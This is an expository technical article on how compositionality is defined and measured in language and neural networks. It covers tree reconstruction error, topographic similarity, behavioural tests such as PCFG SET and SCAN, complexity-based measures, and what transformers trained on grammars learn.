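English adjectives and nouns are partly coupled. Sathe and colleagues examined the 1,000 most frequent adjectives and the 1,000 most frequent nouns in a corpus of more than 385 million words of American English. The joint entropy of the adjective-noun pairs was 15.3 bits. Random combination at the same word frequencies would give 17.7 bits, so the mutual information was 2.4 bits. The pairs were about as varied as 41,000 equally likely pairs, compared with 219,000 under random combination. The probabilities that MPT-30B, a 30-billion-parameter language model, gave to the same pairs implied slightly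 less variety than the corpus showed. A later analysis by Sathe, Flint and colleagues, *Language is only sparsely compositional*, covered corpora in 14 languages and again found values well below the maximum.

The uncoupled template combines words more freely than English does, and coupling restricts them much more than ordinary preferences do. English speakers apply "strong" to some nouns more than others, but they don't reserve it for one noun. A corpus with graded preferences would be closer to natural text than a corpus generated with any of the four values of k.

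English also leaves many combinations unused because they make little sense. Sathe and colleagues asked 1,000 people to rate about 10,000 unattested adjective–noun pairs on a scale from 1 (no sense) to 7 (perfect sense). Most pairs scored low. "Yellow certainty" averaged 1, although "lucky grandmother" averaged 7. The number of combinations in use therefore depends on facts about the world as well as facts about language. Lee and colleagues intended their sentences to be coherent, but their lists still allow combinations such as "crunchy animal" and "inexact surgeon". This shouldn't systematically favour one value of k, because the order of the lists predicts which combinations make sense no better than chance. But it does mean that the corpus with the highest degree of compositionality is not the one most like English.

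### Less variety, but no idioms

In ordinary usage, a less compositional language has more idioms, but coupling doesn't create any. "Strong Thai doctor" refers to a strong doctor from Thailand even if "strong" never appears with another nationality, and Lee and colleagues describe all their unshuffled sentences as literal. By the phrase-level standard, the coherent corpora are therefore equally compositional at every k.

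A code can also have high system-level compositionality when the meanings of its phrases can't be worked out from their parts. Suppose a code has 50 adjectives and 50 nouns, and all 2,500 pairs are in use, but each pair has an arbitrary meaning that users must look up in a book. Its system-level compositionality would be as high as possible, yet someone who knew 2,499 of the meanings couldn't work out the last one. The code would rate very differently under definitions based on how parts map to wholes.

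Whether coupling removes the need to combine meanings depends on what else a model has learned. A model trained only on the k = 3 corpus could treat "strong Thai doctor" as one long word, because nothing in its data would show what "strong" contributes. Pythia's training data contained most of the words in thousands of other contexts, and Pythia is not trained on the coupled corpus, so it needs to combine their meanings as much at k = 3 as at k = 1. For the pretrained models in the study, a higher k therefore makes the set of sentences less varied, but the meaning of each sentence is just as compositional.

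### Combination without hierarchy

The template also lacks the branching structure that makes context-free grammars useful. Its fifth word is always a verb and its tenth always an animal, so a model could identify every word's class by counting, without grouping words into phrases. Counting would fail on Allen-Zhu and Li's cfg3 grammars, whose phrases vary in length.

The template has no recursion either, so it can't produce a phrase like "the nurse who pets the dog that bit the chemist". Every sentence has the same tree, so comparing the coupled corpora can show how representations change with the number of word combinations, but not whether they distinguish shallow trees from deep ones. Lee and colleagues leave recursive embedding to future work.

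## Compositionality as a mapping from parts to wholes

The standard formal definition of compositionality is so loose that it covers even the code book from the previous section, in which every pair of words has an arbitrary meaning. Researchers who want to measure how wholes depend on parts therefore have to add their own restrictions.

### The formal principle

Richard Montague suggested the standard definition in 1970. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a grammar rule F takes the expressions e₁ to eₖ and produces a longer one, and m assigns a meaning to every expression. The assignment is compositional if, for every rule F, there is a function G such that

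m(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ))

Interpreting a combination of parts must give the same meaning as interpreting each part and then combining the meanings. Mathematicians call a map with this property a homomorphism, or structure-preserving map. The function G takes only meanings as input, not the words themselves.

In *From compositional to systematic semantics*, Zadrozny compares two grammars for decimal numerals. One adds digits on the right, so it builds 407 from 40 and 7. The function G(n, d) = 10n + d then gives the value of the whole from the values of its parts. The other adds digits on the left, so it builds 407 from 4 and 07, and no function G can do this. The numerals 7 and 07 have the same value, but putting a 4 in front of them gives 47 and 407, so G(4, 7) would have to equal both.

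Every violation of the principle involves two expressions that have the same meaning but contribute differently to the meaning of a larger expression. Pagin and Westerståhl show in *Compositionality* that, if every part of a meaningful expression is itself meaningful, the principle is equivalent to the rule that replacing parts with synonyms never changes the meaning of the whole. Wilfrid Hodges proved in 2001 that checking one replacement at a time is enough if synonyms can always replace each other without producing nonsense. English may not meet that condition, because "likely" and "probable" mean much the same, but "Jacques is probable to leave" is arguably not a sentence.

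### Why the principle is weak

If only synonyms can violate the principle, a language without synonyms satisfies it automatically. Suppose "red", "blue", "circle" and "square" have their usual meanings, but three phrases have the following ones:

- "red circle" means a pound of sugar
- "red square" means next Tuesday
- "blue circle" means the number nine

These three lines already define G, which maps the meanings of "red" and "circle" to a pound of sugar, and so on. No two words share a meaning, so no two phrases give G the same pair of inputs, and G never needs two values for one pair. The code book passes for the same reason. So does the left-adding grammar for numerals if it has no zero, because every numeral then has a different value.

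The problem remains even when a language has some synonyms. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Crypto-English, a language identical to English except that "Elephants are grey" and "Julius Caesar conquered Gaul" have exchanged meanings, along with all their synonyms. If English satisfies the principle, so does Crypto-English, even though the meanings of "elephants" and "grey" have nothing to do with Caesar conquering Gaul.

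Zadrozny proved a more general result: any assignment of meanings can be turned into a compositional one from which the old meanings are easy to recover. Pagin and Westerståhl get the same effect with a much shorter construction, in which the new meaning of each expression is its old meaning paired with the expression itself. For example, "high seas" now means the pair (open sea, "high seas"). No two expressions share a new meaning, so the principle holds. For Pagin and Westerståhl, this doesn't make compositionality trivial, because the new assignment is of interest only if it agrees with the old one in some suitable sense. The 2020 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia entry similarly questions whether the new "meanings" are meanings at all. The principle does have content once something else settles the meanings. The syntax has to be settled independently too, because Theo Janssen showed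 in 1983 that a free choice of grammar rules can also make almost any language compositional.

This weakness is serious for neural networks because a network's vectors for two different phrases will practically never be exactly equal. The network therefore has no synonyms in the relevant sense, and its representations satisfy the principle whether or not training has taught it anything. A useful test has to limit what G can be. Zadrozny suggests requiring G to belong to a chosen class of functions, such as polynomials. The right-adding grammar for numerals meets this requirement, since 10n + d is a polynomial, and he proves that the left-adding one does not. Another option is to prefer functions with short descriptions, the approach Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) take in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, which the next section covers.

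### Tree reconstruction error

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, turns the definition into a measurement by restricting the operation and allowing an imperfect fit. Tree reconstruction error (TRE) requires a derivation tree for every input x, the model's representation f(x), an operation * for combining two representations, and a distance δ between representations. The calculation has four steps:

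1. Give every basic part i an adjustable vector ηᵢ.
2. Predict the representation of each input by applying the operation up its tree, so that f̂(⟨d, d′⟩) = f̂(d) * f̂(d′) for a node with branches d and d′.
3. Adjust the vectors ηᵢ to make the total distance between predictions and actual representations as small as possible.
4. Average the distance that remains:

TRE = (1/n) Σ δ(f(xᵢ), f̂(dᵢ)), summed over all n inputs

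A TRE of zero means that the operation rebuilds every representation exactly, so a low error counts as high compositionality.

Suppose a model represents each of four phrases by a single number: 3 for "red circle", 5 for "red square", 6 for "blue circle" and 10 for "blue square". Suppose also that the operation is addition and the distance is the absolute difference. If "blue square" were 8, the values red = 1, blue = 4, circle = 2 and square = 4 would reproduce all four numbers exactly. With 10, no values do better than red = 1, blue = 5, circle = 1.5 and square = 4.5. These predict 2.5, 5.5, 6.5 and 9.5, which are each off by 0.5, so the TRE is 0.5. If the operation is multiplication instead, the values red = 1, blue = 2, circle = 3 and square = 5 reproduce all four numbers exactly, so the TRE is 0.

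The score therefore depends on the operation as well as the representations. Andreas notes that if the operation can be anything and every input has its own tree, some operation always gives a TRE of zero. One can define the combination of two parts as whatever the model produced for the whole. This is the triviality argument again, and it is why the experimenter has to commit to a restricted operation in advance.

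Even a restricted operation can fit too easily if the parts rarely recombine. In a coupled corpus where "strong" occurs only with "Thai", addition can rebuild any representation of "strong Thai", because the two words' vectors only have to sum to it. TRE on such two-word phrases would be zero for every model.

Andreas compared TRE with human judgements of compositionality. He trained vectors for words and two-word phrases on 250 million words of news text and calculated TRE with addition as the operation. People had rated the same noun compounds for compositionality from 0 to 5, giving low ratings to phrases like "gravy train" and high ratings to ones like "graduate student". Phrases with a lower TRE tended to have higher ratings, but the correlation was modest, at −0.34. The phrases with the lowest error included "application form" and "polo shirt", and those with the highest included "lip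 service" and "nest egg".

A low TRE doesn't show that representations are informative. If a model gives every input the same vector, addition can rebuild it perfectly. Andreas found a similar problem after training 100 pairs of networks to communicate. In each pair, a speaker network described two objects in a string of symbols and a listener network tried to identify their attributes. A third of the object combinations never appeared in training. Pairs whose languages had a low TRE lost less performance on the new combinations (r = 0.50), but they also tended to perform worse overall (r = 0.57), largely because many of these languages were trivial, with some speakers sending the same message whatever the objects were. A low TRE also wasn't necessary for generalising. Two pairs had languages with errors of 4.30 and 2.96 but earned nearly equal rewards on new combinations, 0.61 and 0.59.

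This matters when comparing checkpoints. In a separate image-classification experiment, Andreas found that TRE was low at the start of training, when the representations hardly distinguished between inputs, then rose and later fell. Only the later fall might reflect learned compositional structure.

*Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) divides the TRE for the inputs' real attributes by the TRE for randomly assigned ones, because some kinds of representation are easier to decompose than others whatever the attributes. The random attributes serve as a baseline, much as random labels do for a probe. The ratio doesn't help with constant representations, since both errors are zero.

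A variant for language models doesn't require fitting vectors for the parts. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) takes a model's own representations of the two parts of a phrase, r(a) and r(b), and searches a chosen family of functions for the one that best predicts the representation of the whole phrase. The experimenter still has to choose the family of functions and decide where to split each phrase. This study takes the splits from annotated syntax trees. A low error would show that the vector for the whole is predictable from the vectors for the parts, but not that the model computes it from them.

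### Topographic similarity

Topographic similarity measures whether similar meanings have similar messages, as they should in a compositional language. It requires neither a tree nor an operation. Henry Brighton and Simon Kirby introduced it in 2006 in research on how languages evolve. Elberg, del Rio and colleagues (2025) use a common version in *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations*. For every pair of inputs, they count the attributes that differ and the positions at which the two messages differ. The topographic similarity is the correlation between these two counts over all pairs. To apply the measure to a model's internal representations, one can replace the count of differing positions with a distance between vectors.

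Here are four codes for the same four meanings:

| Code | red circle | red square | blue circle | blue square | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One letter for colour, one for shape | aa | ab | ba | bb | 1.00 |
| One letter for colour, three for shape | aaaa | abbb | baaa | bbbb | 0.76 |
| Colour only | a | a | b | b | 0.50 |
| First code with the last two messages exchanged | aa | ab | bb | ba | −0.50 |

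Four meanings form six pairs, of which two differ only in colour, two only in shape, and two in both. For the second code, the differences in meaning for these three kinds of pair are 1, 1 and 2, and the differences in message are 1, 3 and 4, which gives a correlation of 0.76. Yet this code is as regular as the first, since anyone who knows its words for red, blue, circle and square can produce every message. It scores lower only because its shape words are longer than its colour words.

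The third code still scores 0.50 although it doesn't encode shape. A middling score could therefore come from a perfectly regular code with words of unequal length, or from a code that leaves out half the information. This is one reason to measure expressiveness separately. Elberg and colleagues do this by checking how accurately a receiver can reconstruct an image from the message.

Andreas gives another case in which the measure misleads. Suppose a system represents arithmetic expressions by their results. It is perfectly compositional, because the value of a sum depends only on the values of its parts, but "2 + 3" and "1 + 4" have the same representation despite their different parts. Distances between expressions may then correlate poorly with distances between representations. Andreas proves that the connection between the two measures runs in one direction. If no input has a reconstruction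 error above ε, and the distances are suitably scaled, then

δ(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ Δ(d, d′) + 2ε

where Δ is the number of edits needed to turn one derivation tree into the other. Inputs with similar trees must have similar representations, but inputs with very different trees may have similar ones too.

The experimenter must choose the attributes and both distances, and these choices affect the score. For example, counting differing attributes treats a change of colour as equal to a change of shape. A model that separates shapes more widely than colours would then score lower, even though the wider separation may be justified.

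### Testing behaviour instead

Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, tested what models do with new combinations, without examining their representations. They built an artificial translation task called PCFG SET. A probabilistic context-free grammar generates instructions for editing strings of letters, and the model has to output the edited string. For example:

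```
append swap F G H , repeat I J   →   H G F I J I J
```

Here "swap" exchanges the first and last letters of F G H, "repeat" writes I J twice, and "append" joins the results. The task has ten such functions, which can be nested to any depth. Their rules determine the correct output for every input, so the task has no idioms or other exceptions unless the researchers add them. Hupkes and colleagues adjusted the grammar's probabilities so that the length and depth of the inputs matched those of English sentences.

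They trained three kinds of network on about 85,000 examples: a recurrent network (an LSTM, which reads its input one token at a time), a convolutional network (which combines neighbouring tokens) and a transformer. They then tested five properties that researchers and philosophers have associated with compositionality:

| Test | What it checks | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
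| Overall accuracy | New inputs of the usual kind | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Systematicity | Pairs of functions that never occurred together in training | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Productivity | Inputs longer than those in training | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Substitutivity, similar contexts | Same output after replacing a word with a synonym | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Substitutivity, different contexts | The same, when one synonym occurred only in very short inputs | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
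| Localism | Same output when the model has to process the parts first | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Overgeneralisation | Applying the general rule to exceptions in the training data | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

The scores for substitutivity and localism measure whether two outputs agree, and the others measure accuracy. Hupkes and colleagues treat overgeneralisation errors, like a child's "goed" for "went", as evidence that a model has learned a rule and not just a list of cases.

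The systematicity result is perhaps the most instructive. The transformer got 92 per cent of ordinary test inputs right, so it must have handled many new combinations of functions and letters. But when the researchers removed four pairs of functions, such as "swap repeat", from the training data, its accuracy on inputs containing those pairs was only 72 per cent. The training data still included both functions of each pair, but not next to each other. Good performance on randomly chosen new examples therefore doesn't guarantee good performance on a kind of combination that is absent from training.

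Localism concerns the order of computation. In arithmetic, 14 − (2 + 3) and 14 − 5 have the same value, so the bracket can be worked out first. The transformer's output matched the result of this part-by-part procedure only 54 per cent of the time. Hupkes and colleagues take such disagreement to mean that a model doesn't compute the whole from the finished meanings of its parts. Unfamiliar inputs may also contribute, because working out a part first can give a function a string of more than five letters, which is longer than any basic string in the training data.

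Hupkes and colleagues did not tune the networks for the task, and they present the scores to illustrate the tests, not to make general claims about the three architectures. But their results fit an earlier pattern. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, a set of navigation commands paired with the correct action sequences. Recurrent networks were almost perfect on a random sample of new commands, but did very badly when the action sequences were longer than in training or when a command used a word they had learned only in isolation.

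Behavioural tests require a grammar and a rule for interpreting every expression, and tests of systematicity and productivity also require control over the training data. The experimenter doesn't have to choose an operation on vectors or a measure of distance between them. A high score is not enough to establish how a model arrives at its answers. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, systematic understanding does not entail compositionality, though compositionality may explain it. Someone could understand "the dog is awake" partly from the meanings of whole sentences they already know, such as "the dog is asleep" and "the cat is awake".

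The 2019 scores come from small networks that learned a single task from scratch, so they are a poor guide to what current language models can do. Current models handle new sentences fluently, and the debate has shifted to how they do it. According to the November 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, researchers are still investigating whether these models encode anything like a recursive syntax or a compositional semantics. If they don't, the main argument for compositionality in human language would be weaker, because a system could handle new sentences without it. Work on small networks continues, and in 2025 Elberg and colleagues still described getting networks to behave compositionally as a major challenge. They cite growing evidence that success depends heavily on the training data, the training objective and the design of the task.

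The older tests are difficult to apply to a large pretrained model because researchers can rarely establish that a combination was missing from its training text. Invented words and functions can partly reduce this problem in tests of systematicity. Localism is easier to test because it only requires comparing two outputs of the same model.

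## Compositionality as compression

Almost any system of representation counts as compositional if the function that combines meanings can be arbitrarily complicated. One remedy is to penalize complexity. In 2024, Elmoznino and colleagues proposed a measure that does this, based on the length of the shortest computer program that can describe a set of representations. The score is low if the program has to list a separate vector for every phrase, and higher if it can build the vectors from a small stock of reusable parts.

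### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. A string that repeats "ab" 5,000 times has very low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. A string of 10,000 "a"s and "b"s chosen by coin toss almost certainly has a complexity of about 10,000 bits, because no program can do much better than list the letters. The conditional complexity K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x given y as input. Andrey Kolmogorov, Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin developed the idea independently in the 1960s.

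The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x. Any general-purpose language can simulate any other, so switching languages adds at most the length of the simulator. This constant hardly matters for a large dataset, but it could outweigh everything else for a toy code with four phrases.

No program can compute K(x) for every x. A researcher can run more and more candidate programs and keep the shortest one that has produced x so far. Its length will eventually reach K(x), but there is no general way to tell when it has. Practical estimates therefore rely on particular compression methods and tend to be too high.

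For data with random variation, the shortest description usually has two parts: a model of the data, and the data encoded using the model. If the model gives an outcome probability p, an efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for it. For example, listing the results of 10,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time takes 10,000 bits. A two-part code uses perhaps 10 bits to state the bias and about 0.47 bits per toss, or 4,700 bits in total. Entropy measures only the bits needed for the tosses. Kolmogorov complexity also includes the length of the model, so it can penalise a complicated meaning function.

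### Representational compositionality

Let Z be a table of vectors, such as a model's representations of 10,000 sentences. Elmoznino and colleagues assume that the shortest program for Z first writes a sequence of symbols for each vector, then converts the sequence into a vector, and finally corrects the errors. They call the sequences "sentences", but these don't have to be in any human language. For a vector that represents a picture, the sentence might name each object and its position. The length of the program has four parts:

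- K(p_w), the cost of describing the language, which is a probability distribution p_w over sentences
- K(W | p_w), the cost of the sentences W, given the language
- K(f), the cost of the meaning function f, which turns sentences into vectors
- K(Z | W, f), the cost of correcting the difference between the predicted and the actual vectors

K(Z) is the smallest possible sum of these four code lengths across all choices of language, sentences and meaning function. Larger errors take more bits to correct. The vectors must be rounded to a fixed precision, since an exact real number could take infinitely many bits.

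The representational compositionality of Z is

C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z | W)

Here K(Z | W) is the number of bits needed for the last two items on the list, the meaning function and the corrections. C(Z) equals 1 plus the ratio of the bits needed to describe the language and its sentences to the bits needed to turn those sentences into vectors, so its minimum is 1. A high score requires sentences that carry a lot of information and a meaning function that is short and accurate.

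A model that gives every input the same vector has a tree reconstruction error of zero, but its C(Z) is only about 1, because the program needs just one word and uses almost no bits to encode sentences. A representation that varies smoothly, with no distinct clusters, also has a low C(Z), because discrete words approximate it badly and the corrections take many bits.

Unlike tree reconstruction error, C(Z) doesn't require the experimenter to supply a tree or an operation for combining parts. The parts are whatever symbols the shortest program uses. For cases where the sentences are already fixed, such as English sentences and a model's vectors for them, Elmoznino and colleagues define a second measure, language-system compositionality:

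Cᴸ(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z | Wᴸ)

Here Wᴸ stands for the given sentences. The program may still use any meaning function, but it can't invent a more convenient language.

### The price of a lookup table

Under C(Z), a meaning function can be a lookup table, but a large table takes a long description. With a vocabulary of V words and sentences of M words, a full table has Vᴹ rows, while a function that combines word vectors needs only V vectors. For the 12-slot template, the table would have 50¹² rows, compared with 600 word vectors. A table covering only a sample of 10,000 sentences needs at most 10,000 rows, which is still about 17 times the number of word vectors.

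Regular codes that map objects to messages can be compressed in the same way. Elberg and colleagues estimate that a typical arbitrary code for n inputs has a complexity of about n log₂ n bits, or 384 bits for 64 objects. If the objects have eight possible colours and eight possible shapes, a regular code needs only 16 words of 3 bits each, or 48 bits in total.

The measure also gives sensible scores to languages with a few exceptions. Crypto-English is English with the meanings of two sentences swapped. Describing it takes the meaning function of English plus a short list of exceptions, so it should score only slightly lower than English. A language made up entirely of idioms would score much lower.

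### Two slots of 50 words

Suppose a model represents phrases such as "strong doctor", with 50 possible adjectives and 50 possible nouns. Each phrase's vector is exactly the sum of an adjective vector and a noun vector, and storing a vector takes 1,000 bits. For a sample of 10,000 phrases, the costs in bits are as follows, leaving out the few bits needed to describe the language:

| Corpus | Sentences | Meaning function using words | Meaning function using pairs | Shortest total | C(Z) |
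|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free combination | 112,900 | 100,000 | 2,500,000 | 212,900 | 2.13 |
| Full coupling | 56,400 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 106,400 | 2.13 |

Under free combination, 100 word vectors can generate all 2,500 possible phrases. Under full coupling, only 50 phrases remain. The 100 word vectors could still generate them, but 50 pair vectors are enough, so the shortest program treats "strong doctor" as a single word. If the coupling were looser, word vectors would give the shorter program once somewhat more than 100 different pairs were in use.

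The two scores are equal. Full coupling halves the number of bits needed to describe the sentences, but it also halves the number needed to describe the meaning function. The scores would differ under other assumptions. If the model placed the two word vectors end to end instead of adding them, each would need to be only half as long, and the score for free combination would rise to 3.26 while the score for full coupling stayed at 2.13. If the vectors weren't exact sums and each phrase needed 20 bits of corrections, the scores would be 1.38 for free combination and 1.23 for full coupling.

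The scores also depend on sample size. With 20,000 phrases, both scores in the table would be 3.26, because the description of the sentences would be twice as long while that of the meaning function would stay the same length. Scores are therefore comparable only between samples of equal size.

The example also shows that C(Z) describes a sample of representations and not the model that produced them. The model adds word vectors in both cases, but the shortest program for the coupled sample leaves out the addition because the sample can be described more briefly without it. A lower C(Z) on one of Lee and colleagues' coupled corpora would therefore not be evidence that a pretrained model had stopped combining words.

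### Tests on artificial representations

Elmoznino and colleagues first checked the definition on vectors they had generated themselves, so that they could calculate every term from the generating program. In the standard setting, they drew 1,000 sentences of 16 words from a vocabulary of 10, gave each word a vector of 4 numbers, and placed the 16 vectors end to end. They then varied one property at a time, with 10 random repetitions:

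- Longer sentences raised C(Z).
- A larger vocabulary raised it at first and then lowered it. The peak came at a larger vocabulary when the sentences were longer.
- Longer word vectors lowered it, because they made individual words more complicated without adding any combinations.
- Giving vectors to chunks of several words, and not to single words, lowered it.

These results match the usual intuitions about compositionality. Topographic similarity moved in the opposite direction for sentence length and vector length.

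The calculation assumes the generating program is the shortest one, which isn't always true. The table for single words contains 40 numbers, and the table for four-word chunks contains 160,000. But 1,000 sentences contain only 4,000 such chunks, so about two thirds of the larger table's 10,000 rows would never be used, and a shorter program would leave them out. The formula therefore overstates the penalty for large chunks, though there still is one.

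A second set of vectors came from context-free grammars. Every word had a vector of 10 numbers, and every rule had a matrix that turned the vectors of two branches into a vector for their parent. The vector at the root represented the sentence. C(Z) fell as Elmoznino and colleagues added rules, either by putting more nonterminals on each level or by adding levels with their own nonterminals. Each rule's matrix had 200 numbers, as many as the vectors of 20 words combined. Adding rules therefore lowers measured compositionality unless it also makes the sentences more informative.

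These tests show that the formula behaves as intended when the answer is known, but not that anyone can measure C(Z) in a trained network, where the language and the meaning function are unknown. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest training a network to compress representations into short sequences of symbols and reconstruct the representations from those sequences, but they did not try it.

### Tests on existing languages

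Language-system compositionality is easier to estimate because the sentences are given. Elmoznino and colleagues used prequential coding, which measures how quickly a network learns to predict Z from the sentences:

1. Encode a first batch of examples without compression.
2. Train a network on the examples encoded so far.
3. Use its predictions to encode the next batch, at a cost of −log₂ p bits for an outcome with predicted probability p.
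4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no examples remain, and add up the costs.

The total covers both the meaning function and the remaining errors. A network can learn a simple function from a few examples, and the rest then take few bits to encode. In a regular code for 64 objects, eight well-chosen objects reveal the words for all eight colours and all eight shapes. In an arbitrary code, knowing how one object is described doesn't help to predict how another will be.

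The researchers first applied Cᴸ to a game in which a speaker network described one of 64 objects to a listener. Each object had two attributes with eight possible values each, and each message had two symbols from a vocabulary of eight. Z was the list of objects, not a network's internal vectors. Under ordinary training, the codes had a Cᴸ of 1, the lowest possible value. Codes scored higher when the researchers used iterated learning, which means periodically resetting the networks and training the new ones on messages from the previous generation. Topographic similarity ranked the two kinds of training in the same order, but unlike Cᴸ, it has no value that means "entirely arbitrary".

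Prequential coding can only overestimate K(Z | Wᴸ), so it tends to underestimate Cᴸ. It would miss a regularity that the predicting network was slow to learn, so an estimate of 1 doesn't prove that a code is arbitrary.

The second application compared human languages. Elmoznino and colleagues used a translation model to translate about 414,000 English image captions into French, Spanish, German and Japanese. They used the vectors of a multilingual sentence model as stand-ins for meanings. They assumed that K(Z) was the same for every language, which let them compare the languages but not give absolute scores. The four languages scored nearly the same, with Japanese slightly higher.

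Elmoznino and colleagues take this as support for the view that all languages are about equally compositional, but the support is weak. All the captions were machine translations of the same English text, which may have made them more alike. The "meanings" came from a single model that may have had more training in some languages than in others. The estimate also started from that model's word vectors, so it measured how hard it was to learn to combine words, but not to learn the words themselves.

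### Structure that appears only in the whole

C(Z) concerns the link between symbols and vectors. A newer definition applies to a single object, such as a string or an image, and involves no meanings. Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, start from the two-part code. For an object x, they take the model from the shortest two-part description and call it m_x. (If several models tie, m_x is the simplest.) It contains the regularities of x and leaves out the random detail. If x consists of the parts a and b, its novel compositional structure is

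K(m_x | m_a, m_b)

This is the number of bits needed to describe the best model of the whole to someone who already has the best models of the parts.

Suppose the sequence "07425316" occurs once in each of two otherwise random strings. Defining an abbreviation for it would save nothing in either string alone. If we join the strings, one definition can cover both copies, so the best model of the joined string contains a rule that neither string's own best model does. Elmoznino and colleagues compare this to programming, where it becomes worth turning a block of code into a shared function once two programs use it.

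The score is close to zero in two other cases. If both strings repeat "01" many times, the rule that describes each string also describes the whole. If one repeats "01" and the other repeats "427", the model of the whole is just the two strings' models side by side.

Algorithmic mutual information, K(a) + K(b) − K(a, b), measures how many bits one saves by compressing two parts together, and it doesn't separate these cases in the same way. Two strings that each repeat "01" share information because the rule has to be stored only once, but joining them reveals no new structure. Apart from exact ties in description length, mutual information is therefore necessary for novel structure but not sufficient.

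Repeating the comparison at different scales gives a compositional structure profile. One can cut a string of 128 symbols into 32 pieces of four, then repeatedly join neighbouring pieces, recording the score at each join, until the string is whole again. A random string should score near zero at every scale. A piece of music should show new structure at many scales, as motifs form phrases and phrases form movements. A collection of independently drawn examples should show new structure only until there are enough of them to identify the common pattern. Lee and colleagues' corpora are of this kind, because the generator draws each sentence independently.

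The profile depends on where one cuts the object. Repeated halving would often cut through the phrases of a cfg3 string, because the phrases vary in length. Elmoznino and colleagues conjecture that the natural way to divide an object is the one that gives the highest total score, but leave the question open.

### Generating strings and images from a profile

To test the definition, Elmoznino and colleagues searched for objects that score highly at every scale and checked whether the results looked compositional. They started with 10,000 random strings of 128 symbols, drawn from a vocabulary of eight, and repeatedly recombined and mutated the highest-scoring ones for 2,000 generations. They modeled each string with a small grammar of abbreviations. For example, the rules A → 01 and B → A A let "B" stand for "0101". When parts are joined, rules inherited from them add nothing to the description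 length, while new rules add their full length.

For comparison, they ran the same search with a reward for the total size of the grammar, wherever its rules came from. In 10 runs of each search, the reward for compositional structure produced more deeply nested grammars, even though they had fewer and shorter rules. Its strings contained repeated patterns made of smaller repeated patterns, whereas the reward for total size produced long, mostly flat repeats. Both searches used the same compressor, so the compressor alone can't explain the difference in nesting.

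Grammars of fixed patterns were too restrictive for images of 64 × 64 pixels, because a shape or texture can recur without repeating the same pixels. Elmoznino and colleagues instead modelled each patch with a small neural network that predicts colour from position. At each join, they measured how much the networks for four quadrants had to change to reproduce the predictions of a network for the whole patch. The images selected for compositional structure had repeated motifs and consistent colours, while the comparison images tended to be unrelated coloured bands. The researchers did only three runs, and they acknowledge that it is hard to judge objectively whether the images contain a hierarchy.

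The scores in both experiments are specific to the compressors used and are not bounds on the ideal quantity. Elmoznino and colleagues don't yet know how much the scores would change with a different compressor. Even for strings, their basic search could miss a long repeat, because it lengthened a repeated pair only if all the pair's copies had the same neighbours. A few unrelated copies could therefore hide the repeat, so they added a second search to find such cases.

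### What gzip can and cannot detect

Lee and colleagues use a simpler method to estimate the Kolmogorov complexity of their corpora. They compress the text with gzip, a general-purpose file compressor, and measure the compressed size. If a stretch of at least three characters also occurs in the previous 32,768, gzip can replace it with a pointer to the earlier copy. It then gives shorter codes to the more common characters and pointers.

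This makes gzip sensitive to coupling. A 17-word template sentence has about 100 characters, so gzip can search roughly the previous 320 sentences. At k = 2, a given pair of coupled words recurs about once every 50 sentences, so gzip almost always finds an earlier copy and can replace both words with one pointer. At k = 1, a pair recurs about once every 2,500 sentences, so gzip finds a copy only about 12 per cent of the time and otherwise has to encode the words separately, which takes more space.

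Synthetic corpora allow a check on such estimates, because the number of random choices is known. Encoding the choices in 10,000 sentences takes about 85 kilobytes at k = 1 and 21 kilobytes at k = 4, plus a little for the template and word lists. The gzip files should be larger, because a pointer has to specify one of thousands of earlier positions rather than one of 50 words. The Kolmogorov complexity is much lower than any of these figures if the sentences came from an ordinary pseudorandom number generator. A short program containing the script, the word lists and the generator's starting value would then reproduce the entire corpus, though no general-purpose compressor would find that program.

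Gzip also cannot detect patterns that don't repeat exact characters. "Strong Thai doctor" and "calm French baker" have the same structure, but gzip cannot represent a class such as "nationality". It is poorly suited to the cfg3 grammars too. With only three symbols, even random text repeats many stretches of eight or nine characters by chance within gzip's range, so a match is weak evidence of a phrase.

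The compressed size of a corpus is at best an estimate of the description length of its sentences, K(p_w) + K(W | p_w). It contains no information about the meaning function, so it can't by itself be used to estimate C(Z). Two identical texts compress to the same size even if every phrase in one is literal and every phrase in the other has an arbitrary meaning assigned by a code book.

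## What transformers trained on a grammar store about its tree

Transformers trained on text from the cfg3 grammars learn far more about the text's structure than gzip can detect. Allen-Zhu and Li tested how well their GPT-2-sized models had learned each language, then looked for the derivation trees in the models' activations.

### How well the models learned the language

Allen-Zhu and Li measured accuracy by having a model generate strings from scratch or complete new strings from their first 50 tokens. They then used dynamic programming to check whether each whole string was grammatical. Most were, but the standard GPT-2 design, which marks each token with its absolute position in the text, did noticeably worse on the two hardest grammars. Variants that compute attention from the distance between tokens did better.

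A model could score well on this test by repeating a few memorised strings, so Allen-Zhu and Li also measured diversity. In samples of 20,000 strings for cfg3f, the hardest grammar, they found no repeats among the sequences of nonterminals four levels below the root. By the birthday paradox, there are probably at least 20,000², or 400 million, such sequences, while the model has only 86 million parameters.

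The last test compared the models' next-token probabilities with the true ones. Even a variant with fixed attention did well, with a KL divergence on cfg3f of 0.0011, about a quarter of standard GPT-2's. Each of this variant's eight heads averages over a set number of preceding tokens, from 1 to 255, whatever those tokens are.

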